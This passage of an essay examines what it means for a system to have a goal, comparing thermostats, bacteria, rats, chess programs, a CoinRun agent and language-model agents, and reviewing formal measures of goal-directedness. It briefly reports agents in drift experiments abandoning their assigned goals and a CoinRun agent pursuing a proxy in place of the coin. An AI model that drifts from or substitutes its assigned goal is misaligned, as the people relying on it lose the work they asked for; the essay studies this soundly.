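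According to an essay in The Transmitter, the defining feature of animal behaviour is the pursuit of goals over long periods, as when a mouse raids a pantry day after day. AlphaEvolve can also pursue a goal for days, so duration alone no longer separates animals from machines. But the mouse comes back because it gets hungry again, while AlphaEvolve starts when someone gives it a problem.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a combination of seven capacities, including representing the world, planning and learning from unexpected results. A system can have each capacity to a different degree. They find that people still set most of the end goals of AI agents, which mainly choose subgoals and plans, whereas humans and other animals also form and change their end goals. They see this as a feature of present systems rather than of artificial agents in general.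 *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) goes further, describing agentic AI as already able to represent, evaluate and revise its own goals. The hotel agent did revise a subgoal when it gave up on adjusting the number of days in a month. The agents in the drift experiments abandoned their assigned goals, but this looks more like a lapse than a revision, because it became more likely as the text grew longer and the models increasingly continued its patterns.

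## What the cases share and how to tell whether a system has a goal

The same few terms describe all eight systems, but different things fill each role.

| System | Where the goal is held | What evaluates | Feedback while acting | Feedback through learning or selection | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The setting on the dial | Subtraction of the reading from the setting | Room temperature | None, unless an installer adjusts the gain | None with proportional control; an assumption of steady weather with integral control |
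| Bacterium | No separate place; its pathway favours rising attractant | Receptor activity relative to its resting level | Changes in concentration | Natural selection | A few seconds of memory, but no map |
| Person with a cursor | The person's intended cursor position | Perceived error | Sight of the cursor | Practice | Some prediction of regular targets |
| Rat at a lever | The value it has learned for the food; no separate place in a habit | That value, which may be out of date | Arrival and taste of food | Strengthening of rewarded presses | What pressing leads to, unless pressing is a habit |
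| Thirsty animal | Perhaps a set point for water | Reduction in drive | Taste, then absorbed water | Prediction errors, probably carried by dopamine | An estimate of what a drink will do |
| Chess program (AlphaZero) | The scores for a win, draw and loss | Value network and search | The opponent's moves | Results of self-play | The rules of chess |
| CoinRun agent | No separate place; its policy favours going right | The critic in training, nothing afterwards | The screen | Coins collected in training | None built in |
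| Language-model agent | The prompt, and any tests it has to pass | Tests, reviewers or its own reasoning | Tool results | Earlier training | A partial one, such as a blurred map of a maze |

An observer can read the goal from a thermostat's dial or an agent's prompt. In the bacterium and the CoinRun agent, no known part holds the goal separately from the behaviour. Their entries in the table are based on experiments in which researchers changed the attractant or moved the coin. Every system senses some effect of its own actions, but the signal may carry little information about the goal, as with the CoinRun agent's screen. Feedback that changes the policy can come from outside the system, as it does for a thermostat and for a single bacterium.

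Another observer might disagree with the goals column and enter food for the bacterium or coins for the CoinRun agent. Several researchers have tried to define goal-directedness precisely enough to settle such disagreements.

### Systems that return to a target

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system without requiring a separate goal or evaluation function. Such a system tends to move from any configuration in a large set, called its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both the thing that changes and whatever changes it, so the thermostat, the heater and the room count as one system.

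One of the essay's examples is a computer program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the current guess, changing 1.4 to 3, the next steps bring it back to 1.414. In most programs, such a change would have no effect, spoil the answer or cause a crash. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because a nudge to one ball changes where they come to rest. A capped bottle of water isn't one either, because the cap keeps the water in but nothing brings back a drop that gets out.

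Flint compares optimizing systems by their robustness, duality and retargetability. Robustness is the variety and size of the disturbances a system can absorb. Duality is how clearly an observer can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part it works on. A robot moving a vase has high duality, while a tree growing to its full size has almost none. Retargetability is whether a tiny change can give the system a different target. Altering a few memory cells could make the robot carry the vase somewhere else, but giving a tree leaves of another shape would require altering the genes in all its cells.

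A ball in a valley satisfies the definition because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, and does so again after a push. Flint accepts this and treats the ball as a weak case. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise stop it. On this view, robustness is a matter of degree, and no sharp line separates the ball alone from the ball with the robot.

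The definition also covers an unheated room. Whatever its starting temperature, the room drifts to the outside temperature, say 5 °C, and returns there after someone briefly uses the oven. With a proportional thermostat with a gain of 4, the room settles at 17 °C instead and returns there five times as fast, but the mathematics is the same. The main difference is that the thermostat has a dial that can change the settled temperature, and the unheated room has nothing like it. Turning the dial from 20 °C to 22 °C raises the settled temperature from 17 °C to 18.6 °C.

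Retargetability therefore fits our intuitions about goals better than robustness does, but it isn't sufficient. Moving a gate in a marble run sends the marbles to a different bowl, but few people would say that the marbles have a goal. Retargetability may not be necessary either. The CoinRun agent's network has no part designed to hold a goal, and researchers changed what the agent pursued by training it on different levels.

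Philosophers met the same difficulty decades ago. According to Okasha, Ernest Nagel identified goal-directed systems by their plasticity (they can reach the goal from different starting points and by different routes) and their persistence (they compensate for disturbances). Nagel had to add another condition to exclude a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, and Okasha finds that condition somewhat obscure. Okasha thinks definitions of this type have failed, partly because they cannot handle goals that a system never reaches. For example, a salmon whose home stream has dried up still swims towards it. Flint's definition has the same problem, since the salmon has no tendency to end up in a stream that no longer exists.

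### When a goal is the better explanation

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, an observer can predict what a system will do from its physical make-up, from what it is designed to do, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett called the last approach the intentional stance, and held that we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

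*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws are a simpler description of a falling stone than "it wants to reach the ground", which would also have to explain why the stone wants to get there along a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple. For a game-playing computer, such as the network that suggests moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, "it wants to win" is shorter than a mechanical description, which would be a huge list of numbers. This is true even when the network plays without any search.

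To turn the comparison into a calculation, Orseau and colleagues begin with even odds that a system is an agent, which mostly makes the best moves for some goal, or a device, which responds to its inputs by some rule. Bayes' rule then gives

probability that it is an agent = A / (A + D),

where A and D are the probabilities that the agent and device descriptions give to the observed behaviour.

In their test, a triangle moves around a grid that contains four coloured balloons. It can be described either as an agent whose goal is one of the balloons or as a device that responds only to its last move and whatever is on the square ahead. Suppose the triangle takes ten steps across empty floor, straight towards the red balloon, with the other three behind it. For the agent description, their formulas give A ≈ ¼ × 1/11 ≈ 0.023. The ¼ is the chance that red is the goal, and the 1/11 comes from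 averaging over agents that make few or many mistakes. For the device description, averaging over all the ways a device could respond to an empty square gives D = 6/(11 × 12 × 13) ≈ 0.0035. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 87%. If it instead follows the walls once round a square room in 40 steps, about half of its steps lead away from any given balloon, and the device description is more than a billion times as probable as the agent description.

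The answer depends on which agents and devices the observer considers. If a device can be any computer program, some devices will include a planner for reaching the red balloon. The agent description can then do better than the device description by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the planner's length, however long the behaviour continues.

Adams and Dickinson's devaluation test compared two descriptions of this kind, one of a device that presses when the lever is there and one of an agent that presses to get food. Both fit a hungry rat, so observing more presses could not have distinguished them while the rat still wanted the food.

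### The utility theorem and its limits

A famous theorem from economics seems to put goals on a firmer footing. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent's preferences between gambles and assumed four things about them:

- The agent can compare any two gambles.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
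- If it prefers A to B, it still does when someone mixes each of them with the same third gamble in the same proportion.

They proved that an agent whose preferences meet these conditions ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. This function is unique except for its zero point and unit.

The proof constructs the utility function from the preferences. Suppose a cyclist most prefers arriving at 10:00, which we assign a utility of 1, and least prefers arriving at 11:00, which we assign a utility of 0. If the cyclist is indifferent between arriving at 10:15 for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of 10:00 and a 30% chance of 11:00, then 10:15 has a utility of 0.7. We can predict that the cyclist would choose 10:15 over an even chance of 10:00 or 11:00, which has an expected utility of 0.5.

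The theorem does not imply that any real agent's preferences meet the conditions, or that an agent whose preferences meet them calculates utilities. It also takes the preferences as given. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) points out that an observer has to know an agent's beliefs to infer its preferences from its behaviour, and has to know its preferences to infer its beliefs. For example, a full rat that keeps pressing may want the food, or it may wrongly expect to enjoy it.

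Nor does the theorem restrict what counts as an outcome, which makes it easy to invent a utility function for any behaviour. Take a system's whole history, meaning everything it senses and does from start to finish, and let

U(history) = 1 if every action in it is the one the system would in fact take at that point, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a heater is stuck at "on" for three hours. With one setting per hour, there are eight possible sequences of on and off. U assigns 1 to on-on-on and 0 to the other seven, so the broken heater maximises U. A rock that stays where it is maximises a function built the same way. We had to know the behaviour to write down U, so we cannot use U to predict anything new about it.

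McGregor and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their framework, an agent tries to make some event happen at least once. Every system that acts without randomness is the only best solution for some combination of goal and environment, such as one in which doing anything else makes success impossible. A system that acts partly at random, as *E. coli* does when it tumbles, cannot be the only best solution, because its behaviour is a mixture of definite plans, at least one of which must do equally well. This restriction no longer holds if the agent has limited memory, because acting at random can then be better than any definite plan.

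The framework also shows why an observer has to attribute beliefs and goals together. Suppose an agent needs at least one success. Its first action succeeds 90% of the time, but the agent cannot tell whether it did. The next action will succeed if the agent chooses A after a success or B after a failure, and fail otherwise. A is more likely to succeed, but the agent should choose B, which raises its chance of at least one success from 90% to 100%. An observer who overlooked this goal might conclude that the agent believed its first action had failed.

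The claim that a system maximises a utility is informative when some behaviour could prove it wrong. One way to make this possible is to leave actions out of the utility function. If a heater's utility depends only on how close the room is to 20 °C, staying stuck at "on" is a bad policy on any warm day. We can also require the function to be simple. "Win" covers every game that AlphaZero will ever play, while a function copied from its moves gets longer with each game. Limiting the function's mathematical form can also work. In control theory, some stable controllers turned out not to minimise any quadratic cost. Powers's test for the controlled variable requires the experimenter to name the variable before disturbing it, so the result can contradict the claim.

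Even with these restrictions, the broken heater maximises the room's temperature, which is a simple goal that doesn't mention any actions. To refute the claim that the heater has this goal, we would need a situation in which switching off made the room hotter, perhaps because a fuse blew after an hour of continuous heating. A heater that was pursuing warmth would then take breaks. Researchers use the same logic when they reverse the effect of a rat's lever to see whether the rat stops pressing it.

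### A score in bits

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that the system pursues a certain utility than by guessing at random.

In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese to the left or to the right. Suppose that it goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. To avoid assuming that only perfect agents have goals, the observer considers mice of every level of competence. For each level, the observer assumes the most random behaviour that achieves it, which adds as little as possible to the assumption that the mouse wants cheese. In a two-way choice, this gives

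probability of choosing the cheese = e^(βu) / (e^(βu) + 1),

where u is the difference in utility between getting the cheese and missing it, and β is how reliably the mouse acts on that difference. With β at zero the mouse chooses at random. The best match for this mouse has e^(βu) = 9, which predicts that it will choose the cheese 90% of the time.

The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to the mouse's actual choice, minus the same average for random guessing. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits:

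- With the goal: 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.137 − 0.332 = −0.469
- Guessing at random: log₂ 0.5 = −1
- Score: −0.469 − (−1) ≈ 0.53 bits

A mouse that chooses the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits, one that always chooses it scores 1, and one that chooses it half the time scores 0. Doubling the utility of cheese doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions. A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 90% of the time scores 0.53, the same as one that chooses it 90% of the time, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative in such cases.

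Scores add up over a series of choices and can be higher when there are more options. A chess program that always finds the single best of 32 legal moves scores 5 bits per move. This is more evidence of a goal than a mouse gives by always choosing the path to the cheese, but it doesn't mean the program is more committed to its goal than the mouse is. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff, and the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for reaching the goal fell because more policies could now reach it. When the researchers used an algorithm to find the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one explained its behaviour better.

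The measure depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses. Every system without randomness gets the maximum score for producing its own actions, so measuring how strongly a language model aims at the text it writes would be pointless. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as the state of the world. The broken heater is still a problem. If half the days are warm, it scores zero for keeping the room near 20 °C, but it scores a full bit per decision for making the room as hot as possible if the algorithm may choose any utility over temperature.

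A high score also applies only to the situations tested. In a version of CoinRun reduced to a choice between left and right, with the coin and the wall both always on the right, an agent that always goes right scores 1 bit for the coin and 1 bit for the wall. If the coin is then on the left half the time, the coin score drops to zero and the wall score stays at 1 bit. Everitt and colleagues' measure for language models addresses a different weakness by comparing a model's performance with its capabilities.

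One of the paper's theorems is relevant to the argument about bacteria and food. If swimming affects how much a cell eats only by changing the concentrations it meets, the cell must score at least as highly for concentration as for food. This measure can therefore never favour food as the goal over the concentrations that lead to it, however much behaviour we observe.

### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

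Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They begin with a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Nothing the mouse does can bring it any, so nobody can distinguish a search for cheese from random wandering. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the mouse zero for cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest possible score in this grid, so all behaviour counts as equally directed at cheese.

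A more natural reading of the zero is that this grid provides no evidence either way. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. A researcher can put the cheese back and see what changes. Nobody can put the Holy Grail back, but we could still see whether the knights change course when someone reports a sighting.

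The argument about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and each of these descriptions can be divided further. Experiments can separate some of them, as methyl-aspartate separated attractant from food. Okasha discusses a similar case from the philosopher Larry Wright. Plankton move up and down in the water each day, and experiments with lamps can show that they are responding to light, although the benefit is probably something else, such as avoiding predators. But some descriptions predict the same behaviour in every test that anyone can run, so there may be no single correct answer. This limits how precisely we can state a goal, but some descriptions are still better than others. For any observer, the tests with moved coins are evidence against the claim that the CoinRun agents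 were mainly after the coin.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the measure treats an agent as if it were alone. When two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. If a chess program's opponent plays by a fixed policy, an observer can avoid this problem by treating the opponent as part of the environment. That approach doesn't work when both players keep adapting to each other.

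Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system can settle what its goal is, because different systems can implement the same goal in completely different ways. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, although they acknowledge that the choice of classifier might explain the failure.

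A failed attempt to find a goal in a system may only mean that the researchers used the wrong tool. When Arghal and colleagues decoded mazes from a language model's internal activity, a simple linear decoder correctly labelled 39% of squares in mazes 11 squares wide, while a small neural network correctly labelled 76%. The neural network labelled the goal's square correctly between 83% and 99% of the time, depending on the size of the maze, though it often gave neighbouring squares the same label. But finding the goal's location in a model doesn't prove that the model is trying to get there, because an accurate representation of the maze would include that location either way. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of them containing a useless key, the model collected the key in 67% of runs.

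Okasha thinks the most promising basis for an objective definition is an inner representation of the goal that helps cause the behaviour. If goal-directed processes turn out not to share this feature, he thinks we should accept that they are not a natural kind, and that we may group them together only because they remind us of our own intentions. The eight cases make this a real possibility. A thermostat's setting could count as a representation of its goal. A bacterium seems to have no such representation, yet most people would sooner attribute a goal to it than to a thermostat.

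Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a conclusion about agency in general that is close to Rajcic and Søgaard's. To decide whether a thermostat is an agent, an observer has to choose where its boundary lies, which causal variables to consider, which goals are meaningful and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. They call these choices a reference frame and regard them as arbitrary. For example, when a person feels their way with a stick, an observer may or may not count the stick as part of the agent.

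*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. It proposes sorting systems into three classes by how they process information, and recognising agency only in the highest. But a quantity can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective. For example, a passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 km/h relative to the ground. The bigger problem for Abel and colleagues is that they leave open how to choose a frame. Physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, but nobody has an equivalent rule for agency.

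### Direction from outside the system

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, treat goal-directedness as a real physical phenomenon but place its source outside the thing that has it. In their field theory, a goal-directed entity moves within a larger field that guides it. For example, a dung beetle that has collected a ball of dung hurries away from the pile before other beetles can steal the ball, using polarised light from the sky to keep its course over stones and through grass. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that hid the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. Nothing in a beetle's brain contains up-to-date information about which way to go, so Babcock and McShea conclude that the light directs it.

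They adopt Nagel's persistence and plasticity and accept the consequences, including that a rock falling down a well is slightly goal-directed, with gravity as its field. But the rock has almost no agency, because they define agency as control by fields within the system itself. Surprisingly, this definition gives a bacterium less agency when it follows a food gradient than when it swims aimlessly without one, even though the aimless one will eventually starve. It also gives a hurricane some agency, because the hurricane's rotation directs the eye that forms inside it.

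Field theory is right that much of the information comes from outside. A bacterium or a person tracking a cursor can do well with little stored knowledge because the surroundings keep supplying the information they need. The theory explains less well why a system goes one way and not the other. If a room is at 20 °C, a heating and cooling system set to 18 °C will cool it and one set to 22 °C will warm it, although both sense the same temperature. In one of Babcock and McShea's own examples, a swimmer moves away from the shore to escape the noise of children playing. A parent looking for a lost child might swim towards the same noise.

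Babcock and McShea's answer to this, and to critics such as Vane-Wright, and Deacon and García-Valdecasas, is that "external" means outside the part that the field guides, so an external field can still be inside the organism. The swimmer's wish for quiet may be a large field of activity in the brain that surrounds and directs the smaller centres controlling movement. This removes the contradiction, but it stretches the word "field" to cover both light in the sky and a wish. Babcock and McShea also say that the theory cannot predict whether a given entity will be goal-directed in a field, because that depends on its internal mechanisms.

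Whether the language-model agent's goal is internal depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. The hotel owner's request gives the agent its direction but comes from outside the model's network. The request is an external goal if the agent is only the network, but an internal set point if the agent also includes the text that the runtime keeps for it.
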